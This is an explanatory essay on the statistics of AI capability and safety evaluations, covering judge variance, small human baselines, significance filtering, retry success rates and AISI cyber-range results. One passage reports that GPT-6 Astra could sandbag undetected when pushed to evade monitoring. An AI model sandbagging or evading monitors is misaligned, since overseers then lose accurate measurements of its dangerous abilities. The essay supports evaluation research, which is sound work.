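Messing studied how much scores on AILuminate, a test of whether models give unsafe answers, depend on the grader. (MLCommons, the nonprofit that publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for the work.) Three AI judges rated 141 answers from four models under several wordings of the instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average rating. Disagreements between judges over particular answers added 17%, and differences in how judges reacted to the wording added 12%. Only 21% came from differences between answers within the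 same category of hazard. Variation between repeated ratings of the same answer by the same judge, under the same wording, contributed less than 0.5%, partly because this noise averages out over so many ratings.

In this test and in another that labeled texts by political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so a correct interval would be two to three times as wide as the usual one.

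More tasks don't fix this. Messing also had AI judges pick the winners of 4,676 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. An interval from one judge and one wording should contain the average verdict of all the judges and wordings 95% of the time. With 100 contests it came reasonably close, but with 2,000 it contained the average only 78% of the time, because the extra contests had narrowed the interval around that one judge's opinion. Adding judges helps a lot at first. On AILuminate, going from one judge and one wording to three of each would cut the standard error by about half, at nine times the cost.

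It is uncertain how far this applies to tests of ability. About 94% of the AILuminate answers were plainly safe, and the judges disagreed over the rest, which were borderline. Judges should disagree less over whether an answer correctly identifies a mistake in a laboratory procedure. When Messing analyzed MMLU, which needs no judge, about 80% of the variance came from the questions and under 3% from the wording of the prompt.

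In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested whether further training changed the behavior of two small models, for example by making them more willing to seek extra resources. Most of the noise, however, came from the models' own variability, so more questions would improve precision more than a better judge would. Kaplan also cites an earlier version of Messing's estimate, 40% to 60%.

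The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Kaplan used the same judge before and after the training, so if the judge was too lenient, the error would affect both scores and cancel. Messing asked how the result would change with a different judge. A developer that compares a score with a fixed threshold is closer to the situation Messing studied, unless the same grader also marked the answers used to set the threshold.

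### Small groups of people

Some thresholds are based on people's test scores. OpenAI set the threshold for TroubleshootingBench at the 80th percentile of the scores of 12 experts with doctorates. A different 12 experts would have produced a different threshold. If the 12 were a random sample of all such experts, the chance that they would all score below the true 80th percentile is 0.8 to the 12th power, or about 7%. In that case, even the best score in the group would be too low a threshold, and more testing of the model would not reveal the error.

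Giving the experts and the model the same questions offers some protection, because if the questions are unusually easy, the experts' scores go up and so does the line. But this works only to the extent that the same questions are hard for people and models. On one of its three benchmarks, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty the question writers had assigned and the difficulty for the models.

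People matter even more in trials that measure whether a model helps novices. One group attempts a task, such as a stand-in for a step in making a pathogen, with the model's help, and a control group has only ordinary resources such as the internet. The model's effect is the difference between the two success rates, and the standard error of that difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the groups.

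Suppose a trial has 20 people in each group, and 50% succeed with the model and 25% without it. The observed success rate doubles with the model, but the standard error of the difference is about 15 points, so the 95% interval for the model's effect runs from −4 to +54 points. The result is consistent with the model making no difference, or with it tripling the success rate.

Giving each participant five tasks would help less than it seems to, because a skilled person will tend to do well on all five. Each participant is a group in Miller's sense, so the number of people matters more than the number of tasks. The same person also can't do one task both with and without the model, because people remember what they learned the first time. The Frontier Model Forum recommends control groups, random assignment and enough participants, and warns that statistical noise in a small trial can hide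 a real ability. It also considers these trials too expensive to run for every model.

### Errors that repetition can't remove

These errors are noise if they are as likely to raise a score as to lower it and would change with a new sample of tasks, attempts, graders or people. Bias is an error that stays in the same direction when the developer repeats the test in the same way.

Weak elicitation biases scores downward. If testers give a model a poor prompt or a broken tool, or the model refuses because of its safety training, it will do worse than it would for a determined attacker. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, also lowers scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without being caught when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

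Leaked answers bias scores upward. If the test questions were in a model's training data, the model may reproduce the solutions without being able to work them out. NIST's new testing program keeps its test data hidden from developers for this reason, as PYMNTS (2026) reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Faulty tasks can bias scores in either direction. OpenAI examined SWE-bench Pro, a public test of software engineering, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some had automatic checks so strict that they rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. Others had checks so lax that they accepted incomplete solutions, which raises scores. Repeating the test doesn't remove this bias, because a check that rejects a correct solution will reject it every time.

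More data can make the decision worse when the test is biased. Model B averages 65% when testers elicit its abilities well, and the score line is 60%. Suppose poor prompting lowers its average to 55%. On a test of 100 tasks, B would cross the line by luck about 16% of the time. On a test of 1,000 tasks, it would cross less than 0.1% of the time. The longer test measures B's performance under poor prompting more precisely, so the developer would almost certainly miss a dangerous model.

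To find a bias, testers have to change something about the test. The Frontier Model Forum suggests varying the prompts, using a version of the model that rarely refuses, checking the training data for test questions, and comparing the results of different kinds of assessment. If a model does much better on published questions than on equally hard unpublished ones, leaked answers are a likely explanation. If a new prompt raises the score by 15 points, the old prompt was too weak, and the new one may also be too weak.

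Messing treats differences between harnesses as noise and averages over them, which makes sense for ranking models. But an attacker will look for the harness that works best, so a developer's average over six harnesses would understate the danger. Using the highest score instead introduces an upward bias. If five harnesses are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be almost 6 points above the true score on average. Retesting the top-scoring harness on new tasks would remove this bias, because the luck in its first score wouldn't carry over.

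## The significance filter and how far it applies

A cutoff can exaggerate scores much as keeping the best result from several harnesses does. If people report or act on a score only when it passes the cutoff, they see too many scores that luck has pushed up. Statisticians call this exaggeration the significance filter and know it mainly from research journals, which tend to publish only statistically significant results. Model A's lucky crossings are only partly like those results.

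### Exaggeration in published research

*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) plots more than a million results from medical papers as z-values. A z-value is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and a result counts as significant if its z-value is above about 2 or below about −2. Strikingly few of the results fall between those limits. Van Zwet and Cator also gathered 732 z-values from preliminary analyses, which researchers run before they choose which results to pursue. Small values were the most common there, so selective reporting probably caused the shortage of them in the published results.

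Luck raises some estimates and lowers others, so an average over all of them would be about right. When the low ones are missing, the average of the rest is too high.

How much a significant estimate exaggerates the true effect depends on the study. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, propose a way to estimate this. A researcher assumes a true effect, based on evidence from outside the study, and calculates what results the same design would produce if it were repeated many times. The exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The Type S (sign) error rate is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction.

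One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a study that found a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle. The standard error was 8.1 points, so only a difference of about 16 points or more could be significant. Opinion polls show that voters rarely change their minds during a campaign, and Gelman and Carlin thought even a 2-point difference was at the upper end of what was plausible. If the true difference is 2 points, the study has 6% power. Significant estimates from such a study would be 9.7 times too large on average, and 24% of them would have the wrong sign.

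With 80% power, the exaggeration is only about 12%, and sign errors almost never happen. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) puts the exaggeration ratio at about 2.9 for a study with 13% power. Earlier researchers had found by simulation that exaggeration increases as power falls, and van Zwet and Cator proved it.

*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2008) cites a review of 25 reported links between genes and diseases. For 24 of them, the first positive report gave a larger effect than the combined estimate from the remaining studies.

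An exaggerated effect also looks easier to replicate than it is. Vasishth and Gelman (2017), in *The statistical significance filter leads to overconfident expectations of replicability*, describe a study with 36 measurements and 15% power. If researchers publish the result only when it is significant, readers who calculate the study's power from the published effect will always get at least 50%, because even an estimate exactly at the cutoff implies that half of all repeats would pass it. Readers can make the same mistake without calculating anything if they see several significant results and conclude that the effect must be reliable.

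Vasishth and Gelman tested this on ten reading experiments, all of which had found an effect in the direction that theory predicted. They combined the experiments to get a better estimate of the effect, and the power they calculated from it was mostly lower than the power implied by each experiment alone. In the worst case, the power implied by a single experiment could have been twelve times too high. The combined estimate may itself be too high, since it also relies on published studies.

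Research on language technology has the same problem. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes two hypothetical dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A survey of 100 people has over 80% power to show that the systems differ, and a survey of 25 has about 30%. The significant results average about 66.5% in surveys of 100 people and 76% in surveys of 25. With 25 people, at least 18 have to agree for the result to be significant, so even the lowest significant result is 72%.

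Card and colleagues then examined GLUE, a set of language understanding tests that many researchers used to compare models. On one of these tests, MRPC, a new model had to beat the best existing one by about 1.6 points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Papers reported an average improvement of 0.6 points. Most of the papers gave no significance test, so the filter in this field was often just a claim to have the best score. Card and colleagues advise scepticism even about significant improvements on MRPC, because they are likely to be exaggerated.

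### How far a lucky crossing overshoots

The size of the effect in a release decision depends on the shape of the bell curve. Let t be a model's true score, s the standard error and c the score line. Let a = (c − t)/s, the number of standard errors from the true score up to the line. Let φ(a) be the height of the standard bell curve at a, and Φ(a) the share of its area to the left of a. The model's measured score is above the line with probability 1 − Φ(a).

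To find the average crossing, take every value z above a, weight it by the height of the curve there, add up the results, and divide by the probability of crossing. The slope of the bell curve at z is −zφ(z), so the sum (the integral of zφ(z) from a upwards) comes to exactly φ(a). The mean score among crossings is therefore

t + s · φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)).

For model A, with a true score of 55% and 100 tasks, a is about 1.005, φ(a) is 0.241 and 1 − Φ(a) is 0.157. Multiplying their ratio, 1.53, by the standard error of 4.97 points gives 7.6 points, so A scores 62.6% on average when it crosses the 60% line.

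The same reasoning applies to scores below the line, whose mean is t − s · φ(a)/Φ(a). Model B has a true score of 65%, but when it scores below the line, it averages 57.5%, which understates its ability by 7.5 points.

| Tasks | A's chance of crossing | A's average score when it crosses | B's chance of falling short | B's average score when it falls short |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 31% | 66.4% | 30% | 54.0% |
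| 100 | 16% | 62.6% | 15% | 57.5% |
| 400 | 2% | 60.9% | 2% | 59.1% |

With more tasks, A's false alarms become much rarer, but the exaggeration in each one shrinks slowly and can't fall below 5 points, because the line is 5 points above A's true score.

B's crossings, by contrast, are only slightly exaggerated. With 100 tasks they average 66.3%, because few of B's scores fall below the line. A and B differ by 10 points in true score, but their crossings differ by less than 4 points on average. A developer who looks only at crossings will therefore find it harder to tell the two kinds of model apart.

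Confidence intervals don't fix this. The range within 1.96 standard errors of A's score contains A's true score in 95% of all tests, but in only 84% of the tests in which A crosses the threshold. Van Zwet and Cator similarly proved that in published studies with power below 50%, the usual interval is too narrow after a significant result.

The illusion that Vasishth and Gelman describe also appears here. A developer who takes A's average crossing score of 62.6% at face value would estimate about a 70% chance that the model crosses the threshold again on 100 new tasks, when its real chance is 16%.

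### The dispute over errors of size and sign

Some statisticians doubt that researchers should calculate Type S and Type M errors. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, calls the Type S error conceptually incoherent. A Type S error differs from an ordinary error in a directional test only by excluding effects of exactly zero, and excluding a single point doesn't change any probability. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, the journal version of the critique, accepts that selection inflates estimated effects but recommends other ways to deal with it. Researchers could report the smallest effect that would have been significant, correct their estimate for selection, or test against the smallest effect that matters instead of against zero.

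Replication Index's *Gelman's Type-S Error* (2026) adds that ordinary power analysis already controls sign errors. These errors almost never occur at 50% power, so researchers who plan for high power need no extra step to control them.

In a reply to Lakens below the original post, Gelman explains that the calculations are meant to help people understand what selection on significance does, so someone who rarely selects on significance can recommend them to others but seldom use them. Gelman still thinks that researchers should analyse a design before almost any study, and that a power calculation can mislead if it ignores errors of size and sign. In a shorter reply to Replication Index, Gelman saw no errors identified in the post, only a preference for different methods.

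Neither side denies that selected results are too large. The critics' case about errors of sign is strong for AI tests. A developer who uses a score line already follows Lakens's recommendation, by comparing the model with a level that matters instead of with zero. Every false alarm is an error of sign relative to that line. A's true score, for example, is 5 points below the line, while its average crossing is 2.6 points above. Precision already measures how common these errors are among crossings, so a separate Type S rate adds little. The error of size is still worth calculating, because somebody who knows only that A crosses 16% of the time wouldn't guess that those crossings are 7.6 points too high on average.

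### Why a crossing on a noisy test is weak evidence

Gelman and Carlin warn against the common view that a researcher who gets a significant result from a low-power study has done something impressive by succeeding under difficult conditions. It is just as tempting to be impressed when a model crosses a danger threshold on a test with only 25 tasks.

How strongly a crossing indicates danger depends on how much more often dangerous models cross the threshold than tolerable ones do. B, the dangerous model, is 44 times as likely to cross as A, the tolerable one, with 400 tasks, 5.4 times as likely with 100, and only 2.3 times as likely with 25. The shortest test also produces the highest-scoring false alarms. When A crosses on 25 tasks, its average score is 66.4%, slightly higher than B's average when B crosses on 100.

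A crossing despite weak elicitation is strong evidence of danger. If poor prompting takes 10 points off both models' averages, B still crosses about 16% of the time on 100 tasks, but A crosses only about once in 800 tests, so B is more than 100 times as likely to cross as A. A crossing on a short test is weak evidence, although "the test was difficult" could describe both cases.

### Where release decisions differ from journals

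The significance filter distorts a scientific literature because the results that fail it are missing. A developer that publishes every score removes this cause of distortion. A's scores that cross the threshold average 62.6%, and its other scores average 53.6%. Weighted by how often each group occurs, the overall average is 55%, A's true score.

Even when all results are published, readers can still apply the filter themselves. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) attributes the exaggeration to selective attention, not to significance tests or p-values as such. Suppose a developer runs ten unrelated tests of 100 tasks, each for a different ability, and the model's true score is 5 points below the line on every one. The chance that at least one measured score crosses the line is 82%. Readers will then focus on that score, which will probably be the most exaggerated of the ten, even though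 the other nine are in the same table.

Publishing every result also doesn't make a narrow crossing more reliable. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, studied results in experimental economics, psychology and social science that only just reach significance (p = 0.05). The expected chance that a same-sized repeat is also significant is between 10% and 25%, depending on the field. They attribute this to low power in the original studies, not publication bias. The figure is similar in the running example if most models are tolerable. With nine models like A for every one like B, a model that scores exactly 60% has about a 23% chance of crossing on a fresh set of tasks. If the two kinds are equally common, the chance is about 50%.

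Another difference is that the developer still has the model. A psychologist who repeats an experiment usually needs new participants, and may wonder whether they differ from the old ones. A developer can give the same model 100 new tasks. Nobody has selected the new score for being high, so if the model is A it will average 55%. (Averaging it with the first score would leave half the exaggeration in place.)

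One later score below the line doesn't show that an earlier crossing was false. Amrhein, Korner-Nievergelt and Roth (2017), in *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*, point out that if two studies of a real effect each have 80% power, there is a 32% chance that only one of them will be significant. Similarly, two tests of model B would fall on opposite sides of the line about 25% of the time, and two tests of model A about 27%.

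A release decision also leads to an action, whereas a journal article presents a claim for readers to believe. If a framework requires the same safeguards at 61% and at 71%, mistaking one for the other does no direct harm. The developer only has to be right about which side of the threshold the model is on. Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, draws a similar distinction when recommending a method for making decisions that depends neither on the usual error rates nor on errors of size and sign. The consequences of each kind of mistake also matter.

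The cutoff itself also makes decisions worse, though. In the blog post *Statistical-significance filtering is a noise amplifier*, Gelman notes that p-values of 0.2 and 0.01 look very different but correspond to z-values of 1.3 and 2.6, a gap that chance alone can easily produce. Two AI models with the same true score of 60% could score 59% and 61%. With a cutoff between those scores, only one would get stronger safeguards. Gelman advises basing decisions on all the estimates, including those that miss a cutoff.

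The size of a crossing matters again when somebody uses it for another purpose. Van Zwet and Cator give the example of medical researchers who plan a large trial around the effect they found in a small pilot study. If that effect was exaggerated, the trial will be too small. A developer could make the same mistake by using the score from a crossing to judge how close a model is to the next capability threshold.

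### What a reader with all the data can conclude

Someone who already knows a score learns nothing more from being told that it crossed the line. A reader who sees 62% can tell that it is above 60%. Yekutieli quotes an argument by the statistician Philip Dawid that rests on this point. In Bayesian statistics, a person starts with a prior, which states how likely each possible true value is before the test, and updates it with the data. Dawid argues that the updated estimate already accounts for all the data, so it is the same whether the person chose the quantity in advance or picked it because the result was striking.

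Suppose a reader knows that the true scores of comparable models follow a bell curve centred on 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the test's standard error is also 5 points. This prior and the test score then deserve equal weight, so the best estimate for a model that scores 62% is halfway between 50% and 62%, at 56%. The chance that its true score is above 60% is about 13%. Statisticians call the adjustment from 62% to 56% shrinkage. Van Zwet and Cator show that if the prior is correct, shrinkage removes the winner's curse, their term for the exaggeration in selected results.

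Shrinkage can also raise an estimate. If comparable models centred on 65%, the best estimate for a model that scored 58% would be 61.5%. That model would probably be above the danger threshold even though its score was below it.

All of this depends on the prior. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 quantities, most of them close to zero, took one noisy measurement of each, and selected the 932 most striking results. Intervals based on the correct prior contained the true value for 95% of the selected quantities. Intervals based on a flat prior, which treats every value as equally likely before seeing the data, contained it for 95% of all 100,000 quantities but only 65% of the selected ones. A reader who takes a test score at face value is in effect using a flat prior. According to *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020), most Bayesians until recently held that selection calls for no adjustment, and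 Yekutieli's work is part of the case that this view doesn't always apply.

The estimate should also depend on how the results were selected. In another of Yekutieli's examples, students differ in ability, and each gets a noisy mark. A college admits those with marks above zero, the average. For an admitted student with a mark of 1, a professor should estimate an ability of 0.5. Suppose instead that each student's ability stays fixed and the mark is drawn only from the part of the student's range above zero. Every student then has a passing mark, whatever their ability, and the estimate for a mark of 1 falls to 0.1. A tester who reran a model until it crossed the threshold, and reported only that run, would put readers in the professor's position in the second case. Readers would need to know about the failed runs to have all the data.

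A sound prior may be hard to find for a new AI model. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), which covers experiments comparing two versions of a product, warns that a poorly calibrated prior can leave most of the exaggeration in place or even increase it. Companies that run many such experiments can estimate the typical effect from past ones. AI developers have fewer past models to learn from, and they build each one to be better than the last. If the 50% prior came from an older generation and the new models really centre on 65%, the adjustment would lower a dangerous model's score of 62% to an estimate of 56%, and the developer would miss a danger that the original score had correctly indicated.

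### The errors that escape checking

In a journal, the doubtful claims are those that passed the cutoff, because luck helped some of them pass and readers then rely on them. In release decisions, the doubtful results are those that fell short of the threshold. If a model crosses the threshold by chance, further checks may correct the error, and if they don't, the public gets a model with more protection than it needed. But a developer that rechecks only crossings can miss a model that fell short by chance and release it without the stronger safeguards. This could happen with a model like B, which has a true score of 65% and a measured score of around 57.5%.

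The share of scores below the line that come from dangerous models like B depends on which models developers test. If models like A and B are equally common, B accounts for about 15% of those scores. If there are nine models like A for every one like B, it accounts for about 2%. The 2% figure is reassuring only if a developer has good reason to think that dangerous models are still rare.

Scientists make a related mistake when they treat a nonsignificant result as proof that there is no effect. Amrhein and colleagues mock this habit in the title of their article. A study too small to detect the curve of the Earth doesn't show that the Earth is flat. Replication Index recommends concluding that an effect is absent only if the whole confidence interval lies within the range of effects too small to matter. A rule-out standard applies the same logic to AI models. With 100 tasks, it clears a model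 only at a score of about 52% or lower, so it would not clear B at its typical unlucky score of 57.5%.

A stricter standard makes misses rarer but more misleading. B scores 52% or lower in about 0.3% of tests, and those scores average about 51%, 14 points below its true score. Van Zwet and Cator make a similar point about proposals for a stricter significance level in science, which would lower power and so could worsen the exaggeration.

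The incentives are probably reversed too. In a blog post about the 2014 paper, Gelman explains that if researchers fixed their analysis in advance, a study with 6% power would give a significant result only 6% of the time, and they would give up the other 94% of the time. Researchers who can choose between many reasonable analyses after seeing the data can nearly always find a significant one. A developer who wants to release a model is instead tempted to choose a reasonable analysis that puts the score below the line. Suppose there were three defensible ways to choose the tasks and prompts, and in the extreme case their scores were unrelated. At least one would put model B below the line 38% of the time, instead of 15% with only one. If developers often chose analyses this way, published scores would have a gap just above the line, whereas results in medical journals have one just below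 the cutoff for significance.

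## Lucky scores and unreliable abilities

When model A crosses the 60% line, it passes by chance. The 100 tasks happen to suit it, or it makes a few lucky guesses. On enough new tasks, its average would return to 55%. People might also say a model passed by chance when it can do something dangerous but usually fails. Suppose a model breaks into a certain simulated network in 5% of its attempts. More testing won't make that result go away, because the model will keep breaking in at about the same rate.

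A's result is a lucky score, which overstates what the model can do. The break-ins show an unreliable ability, which the model really has.

### Success over repeated attempts

If testers run the break-in 1,000 times and the model succeeds 50 times, the standard error is only about 0.7 percentage points. The testers then know the success rate quite precisely, even though chance still decides which attempts succeed.

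If a model has probability p of succeeding on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 5%, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36), and 60 attempts give about 95%.

An average score can hide this. Two models could both score 5% on a test of 100 tasks, where one solves the same five tasks every time and no others, while the second has a 5% chance of solving each task. With 60 attempts at each task, the first model still solves only five tasks, but the second solves about 95 at least once. A developer therefore needs to see how the successes are spread across tasks as well as the average.

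Some testers report both a model's average success rate and the number of tasks it solved at least once. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model had an average success rate of 59% on one set of simulated attacks, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 narrower challenges at least once. A count like this rises with the number of attempts, so readers need to know how many attempts the model had.

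Counting a question as correct if any of several attempts is right can also make guessing look like ability. A model that knows nothing about a subject and guesses at random among four answers will be right at least once in ten attempts on 94% of the questions. Nobody could use those answers, because nothing shows which of the ten are right.

### When a user can exploit an unreliable ability

Repeated attempts help a user most when each one is cheap and success is easy to recognize. Computer attacks often meet both conditions, since an intruder can usually tell whether a break-in worked. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Sixty attempts would cost about $5,100 or $71, and a user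 could run them at the same time to avoid a longer wait. However, the cheaper model may succeed less often.

Retries help much less when the user can't recognize a success. Suppose a novice asks for a laboratory procedure 20 times and one of the 20 answers is correct. If the novice can't see the errors in the other 19, the chance of picking the correct answer is still 5%. The novice could try all 20 in a laboratory, but that may take months and a lot of material. An expert might spot the right answer in an afternoon, so the same model can be more dangerous when an expert uses it.

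A user may also get only one attempt. If a failed attack alerts the defenders, they may fix the weakness before the next one. AISI's simulated networks leave out active defenders, so a failed attempt there only uses up computing time. But an attacker who doesn't care which company to rob can move on to another. With a 5% chance of success at each company, attacking 60 companies gives the same 95% chance of at least one success.

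These figures are correct only if the attempts are independent. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success against half of all networks and no chance against the rest. The average success rate is still 5%, but the chance of breaking into a randomly chosen network at least once in 20 attempts is 44% instead of 64%, and more attempts can never raise it above 50%. Attempts can also build on one another. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that used the progress a different model had already made against a target, which saved time and money. The formula would underestimate the danger in that case.

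### Putting the success rate in the threshold

To judge whether a 5% success rate is dangerous, a developer must first decide how often a model has to succeed to count as dangerous. The capability threshold should specify that rate. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* gives the example of an official deciding whether to allow the release of an AI system that software developers could misuse against critical infrastructure. The threshold in this example is the ability to write code that spreads through a network and causes damage 10% of the time.

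Once that number is set, a developer can distinguish a lucky score from an unreliable ability. A model with a true success rate of 10% has reached the threshold, even though it fails nine times out of ten. A model with a true success rate of 5% is below the threshold but may still get a lucky score. It has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least twice in 20 attempts, which would make it appear to reach 10%, but only about a 3% chance of succeeding at least ten times in 100 attempts.

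The right number depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. Suppose a developer wants to keep an attacker's overall chance of success below 50%. The model's success rate per attempt has to stay below 50% if the attacker gets one attempt, but below about 1.1% if the attacker gets 60 independent attempts.

OpenAI defines Critical cyber ability by what a model "can" do, without specifying a success rate. So two experts could agree that a model succeeds once in 50 attempts and still disagree about whether it can do the task. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends settling such questions while designing the test, because disputes are more damaging after the results are known.

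METR builds reliability into its measure of progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model should complete with a given reliability. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR has estimated horizons by running each model about eight times per task and fitting a curve that relates success to task length. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the longest 50% horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours is expected to fail half of the tasks of that length.

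The horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to define it. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours then has an 80% horizon of just under 7 hours, a quarter as long, because an 80% success rate means odds of four to one. At a 10% success rate the odds are one to nine, so the horizon is nine times as long, or 243 hours. That last figure depends heavily on the assumed curve, but a developer worried about attackers who can retry should care more about the 10% horizon than the 50% one.

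The choice of reliability level matters less for the speed of progress. AISI usually quotes its cyber horizons at 80% reliability, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated the same doubling time, eight months, at 50% and 80%. Kinniment and colleagues now find that METR's horizons double about every 3.6 months. On the same assumed curve, the best model's success rate on a task would rise from 10% to 47% after three doublings, or about 11 months, so an ability that is too unreliable to worry about today may soon become reliable enough to matter.

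The level of a time horizon is also harder to estimate than its growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A threshold set at a fixed number of hours would be subject to the same error.

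### Both kinds of chance in one test

Long tasks tend to produce unreliable abilities, because one mistake can ruin many correct steps. AISI's The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. If a model had an independent 96% chance of getting each step right and couldn't recover from a mistake, it would finish the attack 27% of the time. Raising the chance for each step to 98% would nearly double the success rate, to 52%.

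Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete the whole attack. AISI found that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. The successes were real, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. An exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%.

A later version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The new version may well have been better, but if both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more successes about 26% of the time.

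### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026, AISI published much more consistent results from a harder test called Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes the test as a simulated company network in which a model has to find its own way in and carry out the attack without human help. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it has no deliberate weakness for models to find. AISI spent five months building the network with a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

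Constantin (2026) reports the following results in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The last row is calculated from the number of runs.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successes in completed runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 |
| Median time to succeed | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 |
| Lowest plausible success rate (95% confidence) | 78% | 76% |

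GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

The last row gives the success rate at which an unbroken run of successes would happen only 5% of the time. For 12 successes, that rate is 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%. If GPT-6 Astra had made one more attempt and failed, its figure would drop from 76% to 66%. On this network, both models are far above a 10% threshold and also above 50%. Showing a success rate above 80% would take 14 successes in a row.

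Because of the test conditions, the result is limited evidence about real attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the models had their cyber safeguards switched off, so a member of the public using the released model would not get the same results. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Turning off the safeguards makes sense in a test of ability, but the lack of defenders and the setup error may have made the task easier.

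Repeating the test wouldn't resolve these doubts because, as with GPT-5's simulated attacks on five networks, more runs on the same networks provide little evidence about any other network. GPT-6 Astra also beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all three of Irregular's sets of tests, which makes it less likely that the Zero Energy result was a fluke. However, GPT-6 Astra did not solve any challenge at Irregular's highest difficulty level.

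### What zero successes prove

If a model fails all n attempts, testers can calculate the highest plausible success rate. This is the rate p at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For ten attempts, p is about 26%. Once there are 30 or so attempts, 3/n is a good approximation.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance that a model with a 5% success rate fails them all |
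| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 21% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | almost 0% |

(The upper limit of 17% given earlier for 20 failures comes from a two-sided interval, which is slightly more cautious.)

Ten failures are therefore weak evidence under a rule-out standard. To rule out the 10% success rate in the worked cyber threshold, testers need 29 failures in a row. If the model succeeds once, they can keep going, but they need 45 failures in 46 attempts. They should choose the number of attempts in advance, because stopping once the results look good would make a miss more likely.

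Even a long run of failures in testing may not rule out success by a patient attacker. After ten failures, a success rate of 26% is still plausible, and at that rate an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that the attacker's chance is below 5%, the developer needs about 58 failed test attempts for each attempt the attacker can make, or roughly 580 if the attacker can make ten. At $168 an attempt, those 580 would cost close to $100,000.

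Testers can learn more from each failure by recording how far the model got. A pass-or-fail score treats a model that stops at step 3 of 32 the same as one that stops at step 31. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends checkpoints for this reason, and notes that a model can get 90% of a process right and still score zero. That matters most when a human attacker could supply the missing step.

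Comparing two models takes less evidence than ruling out an ability. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 78% chance of solving Zero Energy, it would fail three times in a row only about 1% of the time. A short run of failures can therefore show that it is worse than GPT-6.2 Astra, but not that it could never succeed.

### When one success is enough

If a threshold depends only on whether a model can ever do something, one verified success shows that the model has met it, provided the model couldn't have succeeded by guessing, remembering the answer or exploiting a fault in the test. For example, a model might find a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, which the maintainers then confirm. Nobody had published the flaw, so the model couldn't have memorized it. A hundred earlier failures would show only that such discoveries are rare.

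Repeating a test until the model succeeds is reasonable when testers are looking for a rare ability, as long as they also report the failures.

If the threshold specifies a success rate, one success may not be enough. At 95% confidence, a model that succeeds on its only attempt could have a true rate as low as 5%, which is below the 10% threshold in the worked example. Two successes in two attempts would put the rate above about 22% at the same confidence.

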